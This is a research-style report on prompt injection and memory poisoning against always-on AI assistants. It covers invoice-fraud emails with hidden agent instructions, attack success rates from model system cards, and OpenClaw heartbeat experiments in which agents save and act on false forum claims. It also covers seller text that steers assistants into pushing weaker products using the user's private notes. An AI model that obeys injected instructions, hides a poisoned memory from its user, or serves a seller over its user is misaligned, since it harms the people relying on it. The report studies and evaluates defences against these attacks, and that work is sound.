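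In Nassi and colleagues' ratings, whether an attack needs the user to act can change its risk level. With their defenses in place, the six likelihood scores add up to 7, an average of 1.17, which is just inside the "unlikely" range that ends at 1.2. An attack that needs no user action scores one point more, and its average of 1.33 makes it "moderately likely". For a threat with critical impact, such as opening the windows, that raises the remaining risk from medium to high. The researchers also warned of zero-click attacks on systems that process messages as they arrive, such as Apple's notification summaries.

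Some of their defenses would also be hard to keep in an always-on assistant. One compares what the assistant does with and without the outside data and asks the user to confirm if the results differ. For the morning-mail assistant, the results would always differ because it has nothing to do without the mail. Another defense stops the assistant from launching other agents once it has read outside data, which would keep it from adding an emailed meeting to the calendar.

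Google has designed Spark to ask the user before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email. Creating a calendar event, which was all Miggo's attack required, may not count as high-stakes. Willison (2026) looked for an explanation of how Spark handles prompt injection and found mainly that each task runs on a fresh, isolated virtual machine. Isolation can keep one task from interfering with another, but a task that sorts the user's mail still needs access to that mail, including any message from an attacker.

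## Hostile instructions in real inboxes, and how often models follow them

Researchers carried out the attacks on Copilot and Gemini as demonstrations, but on October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed an attack by criminals. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails as ordinary invoice fraud with an addition meant for AI agents. They went mainly to financial controllers and carried invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's firm, included a forged email thread below the message, and pointed to a 10% discount that would soon expire.

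Each email also contained an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any agent reading the mailbox. The agent was supposed to forward the message and its invoice to an address at the controller's own company, apparently to get the invoice into the accounts payable process.

This request is modest compared with the one in EchoLeak. Nothing leaves the company, so a rule against emailing outside addresses would not stop it. Forwarding invoices is also routine for a controller's assistant, and a clerk who received this one would see that it came from the controller's mailbox.

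Trent mentions no agent that obeyed. Sublime tried the email on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognized the injection and recommended reporting the message. These results cover only what the models wrote about the email, so we don't know what an agent with a forwarding tool and a standing instruction to deal with invoices would have done.

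The attacker loses almost nothing by adding the hidden text, because the visible fraud still works on a person if no agent reads the mailbox. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

### How common such text is

Until recently, most injections in real email targeted AI security tools rather than agents. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime Security had been seeing tried to make these tools pass a malicious email as safe. Sublime's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls text aimed at security tools "indirect" injection and text aimed at agents "direct" injection, but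 researchers would call both indirect.

The numbers behind such reports are small. One researcher told IT Brew of a few dozen unique cases in one week in which phishers buried harmless-looking text in an email to get it past an AI filter, but the researcher had not seen the technique work.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) provides the broadest count, covering prompts monitored by its parent security company. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed roughly level in early 2026, but detections of long ones rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. Check Point interprets the increase as a sign of indirect injection, because an instruction hidden in a document or web page reaches the model inside a long block of text.

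That reading is plausible, but a prompt's length only suggests where it came from. The figure also describes prompts to AI systems, so it doesn't mean that one email in a hundred is hostile. Some detections may be false positives, since a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would report a rate of 1% even if nobody was attacking.

Scans of the public web give much lower rates. Check Point Research cites one that covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000. About 70% of them were in parts of the page that visitors never see. Marketers and site owners wrote some of them to get AI tools to describe a product or company favorably, so these are more an alignment problem than a theft risk.

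Google ran its own scan by searching for typical phrases, having Gemini classify the matches and checking the results by hand. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to influence search results and simple experiments, according to a summary on daily.dev, but malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This method would miss injections with unusual wording, so the count is a minimum.

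Criminals can now also buy tools for indirect injection. In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers were advertising such tools, some from about $150 a month, according to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Some tools produced malicious emails and PDF files, and others targeted calendar invitations and web pages.

None of these sources measures the share of ordinary email that carries an instruction for an agent, but they suggest that it is small and growing, and that many people writing these instructions are not yet very good at it.

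### What the developers' tests show

Developers use system cards, which describe a model's safety tests, to report how often the model follows injected instructions. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI attacker it trained to write injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it was. The earlier rate matches the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

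GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in the chat. Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded roughly 75 times as often, and an agent that reads mail is exposed to such instructions all day.

The figure available for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, is less reliable. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for the still smaller GPT-6 Luna, crediting both scores to a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI shows these results in a chart and states neither number in the text, though it does write that both models improved substantially on their predecessors. But a score of 95.80% would mean that attacks on GPT-6 Luna succeeded 4.20% of the time, which is worse than the 2.94% that TechRepublic gives for GPT-5.6 Luna. Either the blog misread the chart or OpenAI changed the test between the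 two cards, so 97.13% is at best approximate.

A harder test uses attacks written by people. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs public competitions in indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, reported on one of them. For the Astra card, Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

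Astra thus improved about eighteenfold against GPT-Red and about threefold against Gray Swan's attacks. Training probably explains some of the difference, because a model resists an attacker it was trained against better than an unfamiliar one. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, to which the model became highly resistant, and continued this approach with Astra. The comparison is rough because the two tests also involve different tasks.

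Another test in the Astra card shows that a model can resist one kind of untrusted text and still follow instructions in another. During a browsing task, the agent could find a message board with posts, apparently from other AI agents, that urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed on under 4% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, complied in 52% of samples. GPT-6 Sol complied in 11% and Astra in none. OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke such behavior, so the rates do not predict ordinary use.

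How often attacks succeed also depends on the task. SuperAlign, a third-party blog, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In coding tasks with a restricted set of tools, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

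| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan competition attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan competition attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, restricted tools | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
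| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The rows do not rank the two companies' models, because the tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts all differ.

### Tests with email

Before launching dots, its always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a test much closer to the morning-mail assistant. In each run, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red with realistic senders. GPT-Red had information about the dot's task, its tools and when it had to ask the user for confirmation. The attacks were meant to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks in 100 runs, which included 16,600 attack emails.

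In a second version, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email after seeing how the dot had responded and which tools it had called. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 of these chains of rewrites, and again none succeeded.

These are strong results, but they rule out less than the number of emails suggests. The 166 attacks in a run shared an attacker, a model and a context, so they were not independent trials. There were 100 runs, and if the true chance of a success in each run were 3%, OpenAI would still have seen no successes about one time in twenty.

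Human testers found more by impersonating coworkers and posing as services such as online marketplaces. All their attempts to add outsiders to internal meetings or collect sensitive data for outside addresses failed, but early tests exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies and retested some of the scenarios. It says the remaining known vulnerabilities typically require a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques that span several apps. Permissive instructions are not rare with ambient agents, since users who want their mail handled overnight have reason to give broad ones.

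The result of an informal challenge is consistent with OpenAI's email test. Willison describes about 6,000 attempts to make an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret by sending it email, all of which failed. The agent had instructions never to reveal credentials, run commands, change its own files or send data outside because of anything in an email. Those rules suit a target in a contest better than an assistant whose user wants it to act on mail. Such an assistant may safely refuse every command in an email, but it still has to treat a colleague's request for a document as a reason to look for one.

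Even a weak model can be hard to hijack when it only has to read and report. Narisetty and colleagues tested one that followed none of the injections in its email and calendar tasks, though it followed some in Slack and banking. Together with the results for Claude Opus 4.6, this suggests that an assistant's risk depends at least as much on its tasks as on its model.

### What repetition adds

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Claude Opus 4.5, where *p* was 4.7%, this formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Anthropic measured 33.6% and 63.0%.

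The likeliest reason for the gap is that some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose this attacker can never succeed in 37% of the scenarios, and that each attempt in the others succeeds about 7.5% of the time. The average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what Anthropic measured. Other mixes of easy and hard scenarios would fit too. In all of them, the attacker succeeds early in the vulnerable scenarios, which leaves the resistant ones for later attempts. The measured rates imply that in scenarios that had withstood ten attempts, each further attempt succeeded only about 0.65% of the time on average.

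This is less reassuring for a user whose combination of tasks and tools happens to be vulnerable. In the example, an attacker with a hundred attempts is nearly certain to succeed in a vulnerable scenario, and the safety of other scenarios doesn't protect that user.

An attempt in such a test also differs from a message in an inbox. Most messages are not attacks, so an assistant that reads a hundred emails has faced fewer than a hundred attempts. An attacker in an adaptive test can see the model's response and revise the attack, while a stranger who emails an assistant usually learns nothing unless it replies, visits a link or changes something the stranger can see. Sending many versions also attracts attention. In the challenge Willison describes, Google suspended the account because of the volume of incoming mail.

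Other differences favor the attacker. An ambient agent keeps reading for months and meets many attackers rather than one. A sender can also try one message on thousands of people instead of a hundred messages on one person. Because many of their assistants run on the same model, a message that works on one is likely to work on others, so failures would come in clusters. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers found injections that made simulated agents copy the attack into their own email replies, files and Slack posts. A successful attack like this would produce further attempts from senders the next victim trusts.

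Suppose a user's mailbox receives 200 items a day, or 73,000 a year, and one in 10,000 contains an instruction for an agent. The assistant then faces about seven attempts a year. If each has a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in the year is about 30%. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, it is about 1.5%. A single user may find the lower risk acceptable, but a company with a thousand such mailboxes would have about 15 hijacked assistants a year. These estimates are based on independent attempts and a guessed rate of one in 10,000, which could be far off for a financial controller.

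### The cost of filtering

A filter in front of the model could remove hostile messages before the assistant reads them, but when attacks are rare, most of what it blocks can be legitimate. In the same mailbox, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items would block two legitimate items a day, or about 730 a year. With one real attack every fifty days, it would block about a hundred legitimate items per attack, so even if it caught every attack, about 99% of what it blocked would be legitimate.

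Business mail is hard to filter because it is full of instructions. A colleague might routinely write "Please forward this to accounts", and the attack on the financial controllers made essentially the same request. If the filter silently drops a flagged item, the morning summary omits it, and the user may miss a meeting or a bill. If the filter passes flagged items to the user instead, the user has two more items to check each day, nearly all harmless, and will soon stop checking carefully. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block only one legitimate item every five days, but raising the threshold for an alarm generally lets more attacks through.

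Hidden text looks like a better sign of an attack on an agent than instructions do, since honest senders rarely hide what they write, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes phishers who use invisible characters to disguise words from mail filters, in emails that are malicious but contain no instruction for an agent. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a forged conversation, fully visible, that misled a summarizer. Stripping invisible characters before the model reads a message, as Trent recommends, is easy and would have removed the instruction from the October emails, but it would do nothing about the forged thread.

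Another weakness of a filter built on a language model is that it reads the attacker's text too. The injections that Scholten and Filar saw were attempts to exploit this, and EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier.

### The limits of training

The fall from 3.77% to 0.21% shows that training can make a model much harder to hijack, and unlike a filter, training need not block legitimate mail. But it cannot guarantee protection against attacks that the trainers did not foresee. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published model-level defenses and defeated most of them with adaptive attacks. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

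Willison had expected the email challenge to end differently, and he now thinks the labs' training makes injection attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a single successful attack could do irreversible damage. That would rule out letting the morning-mail assistant pay invoices unattended, but not letting it label messages, since the user could correct a wrong label later.

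## OpenClaw: background checks that change what the agent believes

Injection filters look for instructions to the agent, but a false claim can do harm without containing any. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) demonstrated this on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs all day, keeps notes from one conversation to the next, and can use its owner's email, calendar and files.

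In the paper's example, the agent checks its user's email in the background. One message, apparently from a colleague, recommends a particular version of a program for an upcoming deployment, but the user never reads it. Several days later, the user asks the agent to deploy the program, and the agent chooses that version because it now believes the recommendation. A check on the agent's actions would find nothing wrong, since the user asked for the deployment. The harm is an alignment cost because the agent's choice serves whoever wrote the email.

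### A timer and a shared session

OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. In the January 24, 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues studied, the agent then worked through a short list of things to check, such as an inbox, a news feed or a forum. If something seemed urgent, it alerted the user. Otherwise it replied with a fixed code, and OpenClaw displayed nothing. The chat window also hid the prompt that had started the check and everything the agent had read.

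The heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation. A session is the running record that the model receives as context each time it answers, and the model processed a heartbeat much like another message from the user. A forum post that the agent read at 3 a.m. could still be in its context when the user asked a question at 9 a.m. OpenClaw's developers had a sensible reason for this design, since an agent that knows what its user has been working on can better judge what is worth interrupting them for.

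### From exposure to memory to behavior

Zhang and colleagues divide the process into exposure, memory and behavior. Exposure happens when the agent reads a false claim during a heartbeat. The claim then stays in short-term memory (the session's context), and the agent may also copy it into MEMORY.md, a notes file that OpenClaw loads at the start of later sessions. The claim affects behavior when the agent relies on it to answer a related question from the user. Rehberger had also planted false claims in Gemini's saved memory, but with hidden instructions.

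An agent tends to lose the source of a claim when it saves the claim as a note. When the agent searches the web to answer a user's question, the answer usually includes a link, so the user can see that a claim comes from an anonymous forum post. If the agent saves the same claim as a note, it may leave out the forum and later present the claim as its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering" and argue that it makes the user more likely to trust the claim. They compare it to the sleeper effect, in which people can keep believing something after forgetting that it came from a poor source. Their study had no human participants, so they did not measure the increase in trust, but a user who sees no source has less to check.

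### The MissClaw experiments

For their tests, the researchers built MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum whose members are mostly AI agents. The replica let them control every post and kept false claims from reaching other people's agents.

The researchers ran five OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The agents had the same tools and differed only in a file describing their personality: Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise or Skeptical. There were nine scenarios, three each in software, finance and academic references. In software, the false post recommended a version with a known security flaw. In finance, it favored one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out that service's weakness. In academic references, it cited a paper that does not exist. An answer counted as misled if it recommended the flawed option without mentioning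 the risk or cited the invented paper. Another copy of Haiku judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

The posts made ordinary forum recommendations but contained no instructions for an agent to follow, so an injection filter would have had nothing to detect. Blocking them would have required knowing that a version was vulnerable or that a paper did not exist.

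In the first study, the agent read a post during a heartbeat and immediately received a related question from the user in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary member had written the post, and whether all the comments agreed with it or at least one doubted it. Agreement among the comments mattered more than who wrote the post. A single doubtful comment sharply reduced the effect even when a moderator had written the post, while a post from an ordinary member with unanimous support still misled many agents. This favors attackers, who may find it hard to become a moderator but can easily open several accounts.

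With a moderator's post and unanimous comments, the share of misled answers was 61% for Bold, 58% for Cheerful, 50% for both Curious and Wise, and 17% for Skeptical. The average was 47%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 61%" comes from the most credulous agent under the strongest social pressure. Skeptical's personality file included instructions to ask for sources and distrust popular opinion. A user who chooses an enthusiastic personality for its tone may get an assistant that is easier to fool.

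Web search hardly helped. When the agents could search while answering, the average fell only to 44%, and Bold's rate on the financial questions rose from 67% to 92%. The agents could choose whether to search, and some that did still trusted the forum.

### When the user asks for notes

The second study tested whether a false claim could carry over into a new session. The agent read the post, did some unrelated tasks, and then received either one of four requests to save its notes or no request. The four requests increased in strength, and none mentioned the false claim. The researchers then started a fresh session and asked the related question.

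In the third study, the agent browsed a forum section where only one of 20 posts was false. OpenClaw also trims old material from the context, which could remove the false post before the agent saved anything.

| What the user asked | One post: saved | One post: misled later | With web search | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
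| Casual hint to jot things down | 27% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Polite request to save what it learned | 40% | 24% | 11% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| Instruction to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 42% | 29% | 18% | 11% |

The row of zeros serves as a control. When the agents had saved nothing, they later gave no misled answers, which suggests that the errors in the other rows came from memory and not from gaps in Haiku's knowledge. A user who never asks for notes may still be at risk. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, OpenClaw silently reminds the agent to save anything important before condensing a long conversation to free up space. That reminder could have the same effect as a user's request.

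The strongest request, asking the agent to review the day and save useful findings, is also one a careful user would naturally make. The user has no reason to suspect that the review will include a forum post they never saw.

Searching the web helped more in the later session than in the first study. After the strongest request, it cut misled answers from 73% to 20% in finance, but only from 80% to 60% in software. The software errors should have been the easiest to catch, because public advisories list the flaws, while the financial services were invented. Perhaps an agent becomes more cautious when it finds nothing about a service, but stops looking once it finds that a program is real.

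When the false post was diluted, agents saved false claims less often and gave fewer misled answers, but they still did both. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs at each level, one for each personality in each scenario, so 18% is eight runs. Even if those runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 9% to 31%. The small number of runs probably also explains why agents saved fewer false claims after a firm instruction than after a polite request. On a forum read by thousands of agents, even a rate near 9% would mean that many were misled.

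### How far the results apply

The experiments covered one early version of OpenClaw and one small model, which also acted as the judge. The second and third studies used only the most persuasive condition, a moderator's post with unanimous comments. Email has no close equivalent to a comment thread, so most of what the morning-mail assistant reads would lack the strongest influence in the experiments. An attacker could imitate it with several emails from different senders, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test email. They also used fixed posts, and expect that an attacker who adapted the posts to a particular agent could do better.

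There is some evidence that larger models have the same weakness. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORY Wins All*, used social media comments that expressed an opinion and contained no instructions. With those comments in OpenClaw's memory, GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, followed the attacker's bias in 91% of its answers on two of four kinds of task. Unlike the MissClaw posts, this attack required the user to install an add-on, written by the attacker, that selected which comments to save. The result therefore shows that a strong model will rely on biased notes, but not that it would have saved them without the add-on.

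*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group as the heartbeat study, tested emails that did contain hidden instructions. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, 87.5% of attacks succeeded when the agent read the email in the background and 75.0% when the user had asked it to check the inbox. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%.

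GPT-5.4 saved the false memory in 96% of background cases and 95% of cases where the user was present. The agent's visible output never revealed the attack in the background cases, but its reply did in 18% of cases where the user was present. For this model, then, unattended reading mainly removed the user's chance to notice the attack. These attacks came from a model trained to generate them, and simple injections failed completely against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

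### What OpenClaw changed

On February 16, 2026, an OpenClaw developer proposed deleting a heartbeat from the session's record whenever the agent had found nothing to report. *fix(heartbeat)*, the note accompanying the code, describes the change as a way to keep "zero-information exchanges" out of the model's context. But a heartbeat with nothing to report can still contain information, because the agent may have read a dozen forum posts before deciding that none was urgent.

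Deleting the record would still remove those posts from the conversation, which is useful whatever the motive. It wouldn't help when the agent reports something, because even one alert about an overdue bill would keep the whole check in the record, including a false post left out of the alert. It also wouldn't undo a note that the agent had already written to a file. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat their experiments after the change, and they regard the shared session as the underlying problem.

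In March, the developer George Zhang added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session without the earlier conversation (*Heartbeat*, 2026). The stated benefit was again efficiency, since a heartbeat would use about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of about 100,000. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the option is still off by default, so heartbeats run in the main session unless the option is turned on. The session's record can still contain silent checks that the chat window hides. OpenClaw can also pass a silent result to the model as background for the user's next message, so a heartbeat that shows the user nothing may still influence the next answer.

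Another change, which probably reduces exposure more for ordinary users, is that the default heartbeat no longer automatically determines what to monitor. Users who want regular inbox reviews have to set them up as separate scheduled jobs. This protects people who never wanted background reading, but not the owner of a morning-mail assistant, who would create such a job.

Fresh sessions are the most direct remedy, because a post that never enters the conversation cannot affect it. But they remove the continuity that the shared session was meant to provide. If the user spent the afternoon planning a trip, a heartbeat in a fresh session lacks the context needed to flag an email about a delayed flight as important. The check is also useful only if some of its text reaches the conversation. If the morning summary repeats a false claim and the user replies to the summary, the claim enters the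 conversation anyway.

### Recording where a memory came from

Separate sessions don't help once a false claim has reached a notes file. Many memory systems store everything as plain text, which hides whether a sentence came from the user, a web page or the agent's own reasoning. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes storing each claim with its source and its standing as evidence. This improved results on two tests of long-term memory but required extra computation each time the agent saved something. Sources can also be confused within a single session. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that when coding agents summarize a long conversation, they can make text from documents look like the user's own words.

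OpenClaw has since redesigned its memory to track where its entries came from. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, each entry has one of four origins: the owner, the agent's own work on the owner's material, untrusted outside content, or the system. The origin is a simple information-flow label. OpenClaw's code assigns it and stores it in a database field that the model cannot write to, so an attacker cannot make an email trusted by writing that it comes from the owner.

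A scheduled process that OpenClaw calls dreaming decides what to move from the agent's daily notes into MEMORY.md. It excludes anything with an untrusted or system label, however often the agent has looked it up. Heartbeat sessions cannot supply candidates for long-term memory. The agent can still find untrusted notes by searching, but OpenClaw marks them as untrusted in the results. If this works as described, a post like those on MissClaw could stay in the daily notes without loading automatically in every later session.

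One gap, according to the documentation, is that OpenClaw marks the agent's text as untrusted only after a tool labels its results as coming from the network. Tools that don't do this, such as those that read local files, leave the text unmarked, so an email saved to disk might later be treated as ordinary text.

The mark may leave another gap because it lasts only until the user's next message. In the MissClaw experiments, the agent read the post in the background, and the user asked it to save notes in a later message. By then, the mark would have cleared, but the post could still be in the context. OpenClaw also allows the user to directly request an update to MEMORY.md, and that request led to the most saved falsehoods in the experiments. The experiments predate this design, so they don't show whether the old pathway still works. OpenClaw cautions that controlling promotion by source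 "does not establish immunity to every poisoning attack".

OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), accepted in August, lets organizations apply a stricter rule that excludes whole sources, such as an email connection, from the process that builds long-term memory. The exclusion is a fixed policy that does not depend on the model's judgment, but the plan does not stop the agent from editing its files directly during a session that involves an excluded source.

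Such an exclusion would make the morning-mail assistant much less useful, because much of what it needs to remember arrives by email, such as a client's new address, a supplier's closure in August, or the manager's preference for short replies. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes a tradeoff: outsiders can change what an agent believes if it relies on its memory, but an agent that doubts its memory can no longer learn. The paper concludes that no fixed rule based on a memory's age or source resolves this. Its own method, which estimates whether each memory is authentic, improved both learning and resistance to poisoning, but was not reliably better than a source-based filter against adaptive attacks.

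Source records also help with removing poisoned memories. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted hostile instructions once in each of 155 series of tasks and tracked their effects through five memory systems. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Sometimes the original entry persisted. In other cases the agent acted on it and then stored a record of what it had done, creating a second poisoned entry that would remain if the first were deleted. OpenClaw can trace some memories to their source sessions and delete them together, but OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* says this does not erase everything the agent has seen or written.

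### Reviewing memories before saving them

A person or a program could also check each memory before the agent saves it. Seo and colleagues built an automatic check that caught 82.1% of the biased entries in their tests and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. An assistant that saves 20 harmless notes a day would produce about one false alarm a day, which a user could reasonably review. But nearly one in five biased entries would still be saved, and the attackers in these tests had not adapted to the check.

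In the email experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's complete success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell to 1.8% when a simulated user questioned the agent closely. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, but the user almost always had a sign that something was wrong. A sleeping user cannot ask questions, so an always-on agent would have to hold its proposed memories until morning, as it does its draft replies.

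OpenClaw instead records what its dreaming process has changed in a diary the user can read afterward, and keeps the earlier version of the file. This avoids a daily list of approvals, but it relies on the user to open the diary and recognize a false entry. Someone reading that a certain version of a program is ready for production would probably see nothing odd about it. They would need to know that the advice came from a forum the agent had browsed overnight, so the entry has to keep its source. In the heartbeat study, Zhang and colleagues also suggest stronger checks when an agent is about to use a background memory for a sensitive task. The user is present at that point and can judge whether a stranger's post is a good enough reason to install the software.

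## Sellers who steer an assistant's recommendations

A seller can steer an assistant by adding text that tells it how to present the seller's product. This text doesn't need to say anything false about the product, unlike the forum posts that misled an agent in the OpenClaw experiments. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang et al., October 2026) measured this effect.

The seller in the study picks a product in advance and can write only the text that accompanies it. It cannot change the product's price or listed features, the user's instructions or the assistant's tools, and it has no information about the user. The assistant has that information, so the seller writes general directions and leaves the assistant to fill in the personal details. The same text can then work on many people.

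The text instructs the assistant to keep the product at the center of its advice (which the researchers call Target Control), connect it to the user's needs and history (Private Binding), and offer help adopting it, such as a setup checklist (Prospective Support). A good assistant would do all this for whatever suited its user best, but here the seller has chosen the product.

### How often users chose the seller's product

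The researchers tested 24 kinds of decision, such as choosing a grocery membership or a piece of software. Each had two user profiles and three sets of products, for 144 test blocks per condition. The assistant could propose one of three products, all of which met the user's basic requirements, and the user then decided. The seller's product was the strongest option in one set, a fair competitor in another, and weaker and more expensive in the third. The researchers ran every block with neutral text and again with the steering text, changing nothing else.

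GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, acted as the assistant, and six models simulated the user in turn. The tests ran in three environments for proactive agents. In PARE, the simulated phone described earlier, the assistant could look up the user's notes. TGL determines when to activate the assistant and what context to give it, and ProPerSim retrieves relevant memories automatically.

Target authorization, the share of runs in which the user explicitly chose the seller's product, rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. On average, it rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in PARE, from 15.9% to 62.8% in TGL and from 27.0% to 60.6% in ProPerSim.

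GPT-5's 77-point gain in PARE is so large partly because its baseline was low. With neutral text, it almost never connected the seller's product to the user's notes, and users accepted only 22% of its recommendations of that product. The steering text made GPT-5 use the notes to promote the product. Five other assistants usually used the notes even with neutral text, and their average gain was 27.9 points in PARE, 32.9 in TGL and 26.7 in ProPerSim. A gain of about 30 points is therefore a better guide to assistants in general than 77.

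Steering text also led users to choose a product when they would otherwise have chosen nothing. When GPT-5 played both roles in PARE, the user picked one of the three products in 36% of runs with neutral text and 90% with steering text.

The harm is clearest where the seller's product was the weakest. With GPT-5 as the assistant, no simulated user chose that product when the text was neutral. With steering text, users chose it in 50% to 90% of runs in PARE, 13% to 58% in TGL and 17% to 29% in ProPerSim, depending on the model that played the user.

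In one example, a user needed an API gateway, software that routes requests to a company's programs. The seller's gateway would take 154 hours of engineering work, compared with 134 and 140 for its rivals, and had weaker monitoring. The assistant recommended a rival and advised against the seller's gateway when given neutral text, but recommended the seller's gateway when given steering text. It pointed out that the user wanted to avoid changes to client programs, which a previous gateway had required. It also offered to prepare the configuration, and the user accepted.

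The assistant used what it knew about its user to argue for a product that someone else had selected, which is an alignment cost. No security boundary failed at the user's end, since the assistant had permission to read the notes, no private data left, and the user made the final choice. Wang and colleagues argue that permission to publish text about a product does not include authority to direct another person's agent. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) similarly argues that a buyer's assistant should not become a merchant's "commission engine", and that a company wanting an AI salesperson should run a separate agent that discloses its role.

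### Why personal reasons matter

The researchers also tested parts of the steering text separately. The table gives target authorization with GPT-5 as both assistant and user.

| Text attached to the seller's product | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Promote the product | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Promote it and connect it to the user | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
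| Promote it and offer help | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| All three | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Personal reasons raised acceptance the most in PARE and TGL, and less in ProPerSim, where the assistant already received the user's memories. Offers of help raised acceptance only when the assistant had also given personal reasons. This pattern did not hold for every assistant. With Gemini 3 Pro in PARE, adding an offer of help to plain promotion raised authorization from 58.3% to 75.0%, while adding personal reasons raised it only to 62.5%.

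To test whether personalized proposals succeed just because they contain more detail, the researchers showed the simulated user saved proposals from 43 PARE cases again. The user accepted 55.8% of plain promotional proposals, which were about 446 words long, and 60.5% when they were expanded to 970 words. Proposals that matched the product to the user's situation averaged only 338 words, and the user accepted 90.7% of them. When the researchers substituted a setup that did not match the user's needs, the user rejected every proposal.

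### When the user says no

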